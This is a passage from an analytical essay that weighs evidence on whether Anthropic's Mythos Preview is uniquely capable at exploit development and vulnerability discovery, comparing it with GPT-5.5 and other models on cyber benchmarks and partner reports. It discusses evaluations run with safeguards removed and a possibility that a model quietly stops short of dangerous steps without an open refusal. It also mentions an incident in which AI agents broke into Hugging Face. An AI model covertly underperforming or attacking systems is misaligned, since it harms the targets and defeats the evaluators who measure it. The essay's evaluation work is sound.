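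| Flaws exploited, out of 898 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 71 | 38 | 12 |
| V8 | 38 | 27 | 15 | 2 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 157 | 120 | 54 | 15 |
| Total with the usual defences on | 45 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Flag retrieved through any flaw | 226 | 210 | 65 | 36 |

Both leading models exploited 91 of the same flaws. Mythos Preview exploited another 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the two were equally good, each of those 95 flaws would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 66 to 29 would happen about once in 5,000 tries. Mythos Preview's lead on this test is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The 29 are still important, because they are exactly what a retest of Mythos Preview's successes would have hidden. (Each model had only one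 attempt, so Mythos Preview might have managed some of them on a second.)

In the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview 22 to 12. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability, because other programs constantly rearrange the kernel's memory and many of its flaws depend on exact timing. The counts are small, so luck may explain part of the difference, but these results give no reason to consider Mythos Preview the more dangerous of the two for kernel attacks.

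The lead also nearly disappears, at 226 to 210, if any route to the flag counts. Models often noticed an easier flaw nearby and used it instead. Wang and colleagues had good reason to score only the intended flaw, since old software has many other weaknesses and the model may already know some of them, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Mythos Preview won 18 to 0 on ExploitBench and 157 to 120 on ExploitGym. Most of the difference probably comes from the defences. ExploitGym's main test turns off protections such as shuffling the location of code in memory, while ExploitBench leaves them on. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and reran each model's successes, Mythos Preview's lead in V8 went from 38 against 27 to 17 against 3, much closer to the ExploitBench result. In the kernel, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead, by 8 to 3. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage is therefore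 in breaking through the modern defences of a browser engine, and these results don't show an equal advantage everywhere.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview here too, with an extra instruction file, and only a Claude model judged the results. For most other models, Wang and colleagues used two AI judges and sent disagreements to humans. They checked the judges against human experts on 58 runs, and the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to explain its lead of 37.

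### Did the rivals run with safeguards on?

On ExploitGym, where the filters were off, Wang and colleagues counted trained refusals as failures but reported none from GPT-5.5.

Lee and Brumley joined both companies' access programmes for security researchers so that refusals would not interfere with ExploitBench. OpenAI's programme still blocks malicious activity such as stealing passwords. Lee and Brumley also excluded any run in which the provider had quietly substituted a different model.

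They don't publish a refusal count, but their audit allows a rough upper limit. It covered 615 runs, which is the number one would expect for the five models from companies other than Anthropic (5 × 41 × 3). An automatic check of those runs produced 444 findings of medium severity, and 429 of them were exploits with a fixed memory address written in. The website lists only one other kind of medium finding, which is language that sounds like a refusal. If each case counts as one finding, that leaves

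444 − 429 = 15 possible refusals.

Open refusals cannot account for the whole gap. Even if all 15 refusals were GPT-5.5's, each on a different flaw and each in a run that would otherwise have succeeded, GPT-5.5 would have run its own code for 15 flaws, still fewer than Mythos Preview's 18. However, the check searches for stock phrases, so it could miss a model that quietly stopped short of the dangerous steps.

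Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, handles refusals differently in its CyberBench benchmark. It counts a provider's refusals as failures but publishes how many there were. If a stand-in model answered some of the tasks, readers can switch to a score that counts those tasks as failures too.

### Why GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up

In May 2026 many people believed that GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos Preview. That month, the Schneier on Security post *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) cited the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the two models were comparable and pointed out that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

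Part of the explanation is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, some evaluators tested an early version, an unfinished internal snapshot. Anthropic's Glasswing partners didn't use that version; they received a much stronger one on 7 April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so people who called the two models equal weren't necessarily wrong about the version they had seen.

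Saturated tests were the other cause. When GPT-5.5 came out, many of the benchmarks that people used to compare it with the April version were too easy for both. A standard formula from the theory of testing shows how this hides a difference in ability:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose two hypothetical models differ in ability by 2 units. The stronger one scores 28% on a hard test where the weaker one scores 5%, and 99.3% on an easy test where the weaker one scores 95%. If the easy test has 40 tasks, the difference between their scores is fewer than two tasks, and a few faulty questions could hide it.

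Faulty questions are common. CyberGym, for example, asks models to crash a program through a flaw described in words, and Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the flaw. A perfect model would therefore score around 95%. Scores on ExploitGym could still rise a lot. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of its 898 flaws are exploitable, or about 580, and Mythos Preview had exploited just over a quarter of those.

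Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At the earlier pace of progress, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have been expected around November 2026.

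The two intervals overlap, but the overlap overstates the doubt about which model is better. Some of the uncertainty is about the position of the trend line, and moving the line would shift both models' estimates in the same direction.

More importantly, the index isn't independent of the tests already described. Epoch AI notes that much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench, a test of stealing simulated money from blockchain contracts. Anthropic ran its own models in three of the four, and it helped create SCONE-bench. The index is useful for estimating the size of the lead, but it shouldn't count as further evidence that the lead exists. It also consists mostly of exploit-development tests, so the 7-month lead may not apply to finding vulnerabilities.

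### Ten runs on a simulated network

The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are especially valuable because it ran its tests independently of both companies. In April it reported that Mythos Preview had completed its corporate network range, "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. The model never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

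The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The two models may have seemed equal because Mythos Preview also scored 3 of 10 in the institute's April post, which probably describes the early version. On "Cooling Tower", the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed all ten, as Epoch AI also records.

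Twice as many successes on one range, and the only successes on the other, sound decisive. Fisher's exact test, a method for comparing success rates in small samples, gives a more sober answer. On "The Last Ones" the two models finished 9 of their 20 runs. Suppose they were equally able, so that any of the 20 runs was as likely as any other to be one of the 9. The number of ways to choose k runs from n is written C(n, k), and the chance that Mythos Preview would get 6 or more of the 9 is

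[C(10,6)·C(10,3) + C(10,7)·C(10,2) + C(10,8)·C(10,1) + C(10,9)·C(10,0)] ÷ C(20,9) = 31,060 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.185

The two-sided probability is double this, about 0.37, because an equally lopsided result in GPT-5.5's favour would have been just as surprising. For "Cooling Tower", the chance that all three successes would be Mythos Preview's is C(10,3) ÷ C(20,3) = 120 ÷ 1,140, or about 0.105, which gives a two-sided probability of 0.21.

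| Range | Newer Mythos Preview | Rival | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | Any one rival, 0 of 10 | 0.21 |

Researchers usually want this probability, the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they rule out luck. With ten runs each, Mythos Preview would have needed 9 successes on "The Last Ones" against GPT-5.5's 3, or 5 on "Cooling Tower" against none. If the true success rates are 60% and 30%, the institute would need about 40 to 50 runs of each model to have a good chance of confirming the difference. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, also has a p-value of 0.37, so this range alone doesn't establish that the newer version is better.

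A high p-value is not evidence that the models are equal. The ranges favour Mythos Preview both times and agree with the larger benchmarks. The "Cooling Tower" result is also stronger evidence when Mythos Preview is compared with its rivals as a group than with any one of them. For instance, if five rivals had ten runs each, the chance that all three successes would go to Mythos Preview by luck would be 120 ÷ 34,220, or about 0.35%. That would be good evidence that Mythos Preview is better than the typical rival, but it wouldn't settle whether it is better than GPT-5.5 in particular.

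Counting steps gives more information from a small number of runs, because a run that stops at step 31 of 32 scores higher than one that stops at step 5. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 on this measure in the April test. The institute allowed each run 100 million tokens (short pieces of text), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

### How long did the lead last?

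A claim that only one model can do something is true only for a time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) questioned that forecast on 5 May, less than a month after the announcement. Whether GPT-5.5 had disproved it depends on what "similar" means. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 was three quarters as successful as Mythos Preview, which many people would call similar, but it did far worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which was published ten days after the Axios article.

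Anthropic moved ahead again in June with Mythos 5, though only slightly. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol arrived soon afterwards. Epoch AI described both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol as very large leaps above the earlier trend on its cyber index, in a post about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two companies now had models of roughly this class, and both offered their models' full abilities only through access programmes.

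In mid-May, Mythos Preview was the only model tested on ExploitBench that could regularly run its own code in V8 with the defences on. That was no longer true by September, when GPT-6 Astra achieved its perfect score. This was five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, slightly sooner than the early end of Anthropic's forecast. Because Astra reached the maximum score, ExploitBench cannot show how far it is ahead of Mythos 5, or whether it is ahead at all on harder targets.

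How soon open-weight models catch up matters more to anyone who hopes to keep these abilities restricted. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026.

That may well be too soon. When progress comes in jumps, models released a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview, but it exploited 15 of the ExploitGym flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 157. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview, which means between March and June 2027. These dates are very approximate because the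 7-month estimate has a wide uncertainty interval.

Kimi K3 failed to run its own code for any of the ExploitBench flaws, which fits the later dates better. But GPT-5.5 also scored zero with the standard scaffold and then succeeded twice with a different one, so CAISI's set-up may partly explain Kimi K3's zero.

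## Was it the model, or the money and effort around it?

The benchmarks that favour Mythos Preview mostly test exploit development. For vulnerability discovery, people more often cite the number of flaws that organisations found once they had the model. Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organisations in Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports more than 10,000 flaws of that severity across about 50 partners. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

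But the model wasn't the only thing that changed. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits, enough for 5,000 searches like its $20,000 search of OpenBSD. Partners also assigned staff to the work and built new tools. The number of flaws an organisation fixes is roughly a product of three things:

flaws fixed = spending × flaws found per dollar × share that staff confirm and fix

A better model or a better scaffold mainly raises the middle term. Epoch AI's figure for May is 3.62 times the baseline. If the organisations had tripled their spending on searches and found flaws at the old rate, the model and everything else would account for only a factor of about 1.2 (3.62 ÷ 3). Nobody has published how much their spending rose, and Epoch AI names spending as a possible cause of the surge.

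A 2025 baseline also can't separate Mythos Preview's contribution from those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which both came out in 2026. Ordinary models can produce a surge too. Anthropic reports that customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after the launch of Claude Security, its code-scanning product.

The last term, staff time, limits the count. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger in September. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, some of them from other Claude models, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Anthropic says that human review is the slowest step. The number of published CVEs therefore depends heavily on how many people were available to check the findings and fix them.

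Most of the findings seem to be real. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as genuine, but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity found a similar gap in the ledger, where Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical and the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that high. These results don't show whether an earlier model could have found the same flaws for the same money.

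### Firefox

Mozilla's Firefox browser is the best-documented case. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's announcement that work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and work with an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Anthropic cites this as a more than tenfold increase. But PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that the 22 came from a two-week search by Anthropic's team in February. Mozilla then built a much larger operation. A fair comparison would also need results for Opus 4.6 in the larger operation and Mythos Preview in the smaller search, and both are missing.

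| | Anthropic's two-week search | Mozilla's full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 22 flaws | No published count |
| Mythos Preview | Not run, as far as is known | 271 flaws |

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a pipeline that searches much as Anthropic's team did, with each copy of the model working on one file. Vo (2026), who interviewed Mozilla's Brian Grinstead, reports that the pipeline keeps a finding only if the scaffold can reproduce a crash. Other parts of the pipeline remove duplicates and track repairs. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April.

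Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox* summarizes Grinstead's view that the model is "only half the story". "Half" can't be a measurement, because nobody has published the missing results. It's also hard to divide the credit when the effects multiply. If a better pipeline quadrupled the yield and a better model tripled it, the total would rise twelvefold, and removing either improvement would eliminate most of the increase.

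Some evidence suggests that the model contributed a good deal. Mozilla had already used Opus 4.6 in its pipeline, with good results, before switching to Mythos Preview, so the new model found flaws that the old one had missed. Most of these flaws were also serious, with Mozilla rating 180 of the 271 as high-severity, compared with 14 of the earlier 22. To get this increase from effort alone, Mozilla would probably have had to search far more than twelve times as much, because repeated searches with one model keep finding the same flaws. But a difference that large is possible, as Mozilla ran many machines in parallel and its first trials with Opus 4.6 looked for only one type of flaw.

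Besides the 271 April fixes credited to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's staff found another 111. Roughly a third of those came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models in the same pipeline and a third from older techniques. That makes about 308 fixes for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models. The gap could be due to the model or to how much each model was used. Mozilla doesn't report how many runs each had, and it had presumably moved most of the work to Mythos Preview by then.

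If Mozilla's phrase "early version" means the unfinished snapshot that roughly matched GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.5 might have found a similar number in the same pipeline.

### What other partners compared

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, came closest to a controlled comparison. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and ran other frontier models through the same scaffold. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they often described a bug well and then stopped, and they fell short at combining several small bugs into one working attack. This fits the benchmarks, where Mythos Preview's clearest lead is in building exploits.

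Cloudflare published no counts or budgets for the comparison, and it had used Mythos Preview to adapt the scaffold to that model's strengths. It also notes that its copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of generally available models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Cloudflare doesn't say whether it had those safeguards lifted for the test, so some of the other models' unfinished attacks may have been refusals. But rival models also fell behind on the benchmarks with their filters off, so ability probably explains most of the difference.

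Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs where it would normally find 5 to 10 in a month. The company used Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, and hasn't said which model found which bugs. About 30% of the reports were false alarms at first, and the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave Anthropic's programme much less detail. Epoch AI relays AWS's claim that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and helped AWS strengthen some of its best-tested code.

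In a passage that Anthropic quotes, XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, describes Mythos Preview's precision as unprecedented "on a token-for-token basis". This comparison doesn't account for differences in the price of tokens. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* notes that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper to run, and that XBOW considers it probably the better choice for most purposes.

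| Organisation | Compared Mythos Preview with | Equal effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Opus 4.6 | No |
| Cloudflare | Other frontier models | Same scaffold, budgets unknown |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its usual month, without separating the models | No |
| AWS | Earlier models, without figures | Unknown |
| XBOW | Other current models | In tokens, but not in money |

### curl

Curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, provided a kind of natural experiment because other AI tools had already searched its code. If Mythos Preview could find flaws that those tools can't, it should have found some in curl. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's founder and lead developer, reports that AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous 8 to 10 months, and that probably a dozen or more of the findings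 became CVEs.

On 6 May, Stenberg received a report on a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. (Epoch AI counts that bug as a false alarm too, which is why some accounts give four false alarms.) The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

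Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. He allowed that the model might be slightly better and might do much better on other code. He also pointed out that the first tools to scan curl had the easiest bugs to find, so comparing raw totals would be unfair to Mythos.

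One reply is that curl had few flaws left to find. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that curl offers attackers fewer ways in than a browser or an operating system, and that Firefox and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience. But *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), an account of a developers' meeting in late May, reports twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication. That was a record for the project, with half the release cycle still to go. One of the twelve was presumably the Mythos finding. Mythos had missed the others unless they had been reported before 6 May or arose from newer code.

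This is fairly strong evidence that a single scan with Mythos doesn't find everything. It is weaker evidence about how Mythos compares with its rivals, because this time more effort went into searches with other models. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, double the 2025 rate, from many researchers who use AI extensively. Mythos had one scan, run by an unnamed person with an unknown budget. The report describes a review based on reading source code, whereas Mozilla's pipeline ran test cases to confirm each suspected flaw. A fair test would have given Mythos as many attempts as the other researchers had, or given another model one scan with the same method on the same day.

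### How much a scaffold or a bigger budget can change

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) directly measures the scaffold's effect. The test used 144 confirmed flaws of one type, in which a user can open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds, one of which Semgrep sells, and the share of flaws the model found varied by a factor of 6.5. Among models without a specialised scaffold, the share ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%, a factor of 5.7. On this test, the choice of scaffold mattered about as much as the choice of model, which partly supports AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model.

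Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws (13.9%) and came 15th of 17. This is a poor measure of the model because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which searches for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored those results by a different method. In one of its three scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Mythos. Someone testing only that combination might have concluded that Sol was the weaker model.

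Computing budget has a similar effect. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that recent models make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow. About 8% of its tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled:

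success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

If each doubling adds 5 percentage points, a model 15 points behind another could catch up with three doublings, or eight times the tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, so a company could easily afford the extra tokens. But AISI found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so b is larger for them. An older model may stop improving before it catches up, however much anyone spends.

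AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, contains a small example of a larger token budget closing a gap between two models. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. Since both models solved all six once they had enough tokens, these tasks can't show whether Mythos Preview is much better at harder ones.

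In the same post, AISI wrote that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases". In context, AISI meant the newer version of Mythos Preview, a changed model under the same name. Axios instead attributed the jumps to extra computing power when the model runs. The evidence about extra computing power comes from AISI's separate tests with larger token limits.

The missing comparison for vulnerability discovery would not be very expensive. Vidoc Security's *Why Mythos doesn't change much* reports that the company partially reproduced Anthropic's findings with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for under $30 per file. At that price, scanning the roughly 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files that AISLE searched would cost at most about $1.05 million, or about 1% of the credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing. Reviewers would also have to check the results, which might well cost more than the scan.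 As of early October 2026, neither Anthropic nor any partner seems to have published such a comparison.

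## How should an evaluator test a claim that one model is unique?

A rival model can fail a task because it refused, its scaffold was poor, the tester stopped too early, or it can't do the task. Only the last of these supports a claim that another model is unique, so an evaluator has to rule out the other explanations first. The order of the steps matters, because care in a later step can't make up for an earlier mistake. Nobody seems to have published a test of Mythos Preview that includes all of these steps.

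### Write down the claim and what would refute it

The claim that "Mythos Preview is uniquely good at finding flaws" is too vague to disprove. A testable version might be that Mythos Preview finds the 27-year-old flaw when given OpenBSD's source code, $20,000 of computing and no human help after the first prompt, and that no other model on sale on 7 April 2026 finds it under the same conditions.

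An evaluator must use the same success threshold for every model when deciding what it "can" do. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found that flaw once in about a thousand runs. If that rate counts as an ability for Mythos Preview, it must also count as one for Opus 4.6.

Writing all this down in advance stops the evaluator from choosing the tests that gave the desired answer. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand. In DeepSeek's own report, the model had competed with leading American models on a range of benchmarks, but the model did worse on some tests that DeepSeek hadn't featured, including a cyber test. A developer's choice of benchmarks can give a misleading impression even if every published score is accurate.

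Researchers call this kind of commitment preregistration, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. If the plan names unpatched flaws, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as Anthropic did with its bug reports, and release the plan later.

### Choose comparators that might succeed

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a model is unique, so the evaluator should test the models most likely to provide one, usually the best from rival companies. Comparing the model with its predecessor is also useful because it shows what the new version added. Testing an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 shows what users would still have if every company withdrew its products.

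A claim that one model is unique is much weaker if the test leaves out competing developers' models. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated SCONE-bench with 12 blockchain contracts and reported that only Mythos Preview exploited all of them. For one contract, no other model succeeded in eight tries. But the results they charted were for Anthropic's models, so they are evidence that Mythos Preview is better than its predecessors and little evidence of how it compares with GPT-5.5.

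The evaluator should also compare the model with conventional tools such as fuzzers. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. If a fuzzer finds the flaw on the same budget, the model isn't unique. The age of a flaw can't replace this test, because a flaw may have gone unreported for 27 years only because nobody had run a fuzzer on that code for a week.

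Skilled people are the most expensive baseline. Their results depend on how much expertise and time they have, what they may look up and how well the tester pays them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists these among the choices that affect a human baseline.

Expert opinion is easier to get but much less reliable. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time. Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, wrote that he had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. The result is impressive, but the two experts had decided the plan wasn't worth trying, rather than trying it and failing.

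Attackers can also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing models one at a time misses cases where one model supplies the ideas and another carries them out. It is therefore fair to compare an expensive model with a pair of cheaper ones working together.

### Make the conditions equal

An evaluator should address safeguards first, because a blocked run can't be used to measure the effect of the scaffold or the budget. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers testing their models before adding any safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. A claim about ability needs results without safeguards for every model. It would be a mistake to compare the new model without safeguards to its rivals as sold. On ExploitGym, that would have reduced GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to zero.

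The tester also has to choose whether to run every model in the same scaffold, as ExploitBench did for its main results, or each in the one its developer recommends, as ExploitGym did. A shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. With separate scaffolds, the results reflect the developers' engineering as well as the models' abilities.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators score every model's output in the same way. The guidance allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to learn what each model can do. Varying them suits a test of uniqueness, because a rival's best result is the one that could refute the claim.

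The scaffold matters more in some tests than in others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding programs that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither program did better than the default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when it worked through Codex. An evaluator can't know in advance whether the scaffold will matter, so it is safest to try both a default scaffold and the developer's own program and count the better result.

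Testers should also put equal effort into improving the prompts for each model. If a tester spends a month adapting prompts to the new model and an afternoon on its rival, the comparison is unfair even with the same scaffold. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for a first look, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final test. Testers shouldn't look at the final tasks until they finish tuning, or they may fit the prompts to the answers.

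Every model should get the same hints, because retests of the flaws Anthropic reported showed that naming the vulnerable function can hide most of the difference between models. Every model should also get the same computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% when the budget on two simulated networks rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. In its Mythos Preview post, the AI Security Institute plotted most models up to 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones", but stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million. Those two old models would probably have failed anyway, but giving a close rival a smaller budget could change the result. An evaluator can also plot success against money spent, which helps when one model's tokens cost much more than another's.

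The number of attempts has to match as well. If a model succeeds in a single run with probability p, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score 57% if the tester counted the best of 8 runs, and 81% with the best of 16. Epoch AI lists single-attempt scores for many cyber benchmarks, the best of 8 for SCONE-bench and the best of 16 for OpenAI's simulated networks. Scores on the same benchmark are comparable if every model had the same number of attempts, but scores are not comparable across benchmarks that allow different numbers of attempts.

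### Use unpublished tasks, controls and outside checks

A rival model may succeed on a published task because its training data described the flaw, so that success can wrongly refute a claim of uniqueness. Cheng and colleagues chose their 12 SCONE-bench exploits because they were reported after every tested model's training data ended. This keeps the answers out of the training data, but the tester also has to cut off internet access. Few tasks are recent enough, and those that are become useless for testing later models whose training data include them.

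The security company Irregular goes further by testing models on real systems. *FrontierCyber* describes early runs that found previously unknown flaws, including a chain of several in a mobile device. No model can have memorised such flaws. But nobody knows beforehand how many flaws a real system has, so a tester can count the flaws a model finds but can't calculate what share it missed.

Discovery tests also need negative controls, such as repaired code, and the person grading the answers shouldn't know which items are repaired. For exploits, the control can be automatic. ExploitBench checks its simpler steps by running the model's code on both the flawed and the repaired program, and the model gets no credit if the effect is the same on both.

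The results should list blocks, refusals and failed attempts separately. Testers also need to read transcripts, because some refusals are subtle and a provider may serve a degraded copy of a model. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This check is especially useful for a rival model, since the tester may have little reason to wonder why it did badly.

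Finally, someone with no stake in the answer should run the test or at least check the transcripts. If that isn't possible, the tester can involve people with opposing interests. According to Cheng and colleagues, security researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all contributed to ExploitGym, so each company had someone who could object to a design that favoured the others.

### Reading a crossed design

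A crossed design tests every combination of model, safeguards and hints, so the evaluator can change one while keeping the others fixed. Suppose Model P's developer claims that only P can find a certain kind of flaw. Model Q is a rival company's product, and Model R is open-weight. An evaluator collects 60 unpublished flaws. Each model gets three fresh runs at each flaw, one with the whole codebase, one with the right file and one with only the vulnerable function. Each model uses its best scaffold and has the same budget. The last column shows how many of 60 repaired functions each model wrongly called vulnerable. All the figures are invented.

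| Model | Found in whole codebase | Found in file | Found in function | False alarms on repaired functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, safeguards off | 24 | 36 | 54 | 3 |
| P, safeguards on | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Q, safeguards off | 6 | 24 | 51 | 9 |
| Q, safeguards on | 1 | 4 | 30 | 5 |
| R, refusals removed | 0 | 12 | 45 | 39 |

Subtracting one cell from another answers a specific question.

| Question | Calculation | Difference |
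|---|---|---|
| How much better is P than Q at an unaided search? | P off − Q off, whole codebase | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| How much do P's safeguards withhold? | P off − P on, whole codebase | 24 − 0 = 24 |
| How much ability does Q's public version hide? | Q off − Q on, whole codebase | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| What does an ordinary customer gain by choosing P over Q? | P on − Q on, whole codebase | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| How much better is P once someone has located the flaw? | P off − Q off, function | 54 − 51 = 3 |

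P's lead over Q shrinks from 18 flaws to 12 and then to 3 as the hints get stronger, so most of P's advantage is in searching for flaws. A critic who tested only isolated functions would find a lead of 3 and conclude that the ability is common. P's developer, comparing its unrestricted model with the public version of Q, would find a lead of 23 (24 − 1). Both figures would be correct, but Q's safeguards account for 5 of the developer's 23.

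The claim that only P can find such flaws unaided is false, because Q found six. The claim that P finds them about four times as often as Q is well supported, because luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests. R succeeded with 45 isolated functions, compared with P's 54, but it also flagged 39 of the 60 repaired functions, so someone who didn't already know the answers would have trouble using its reports.

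### How many failures are enough?

R found none of the 60 flaws when it had to search the whole codebase, but this doesn't mean that its success rate is zero. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with n failures is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

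| Runs, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

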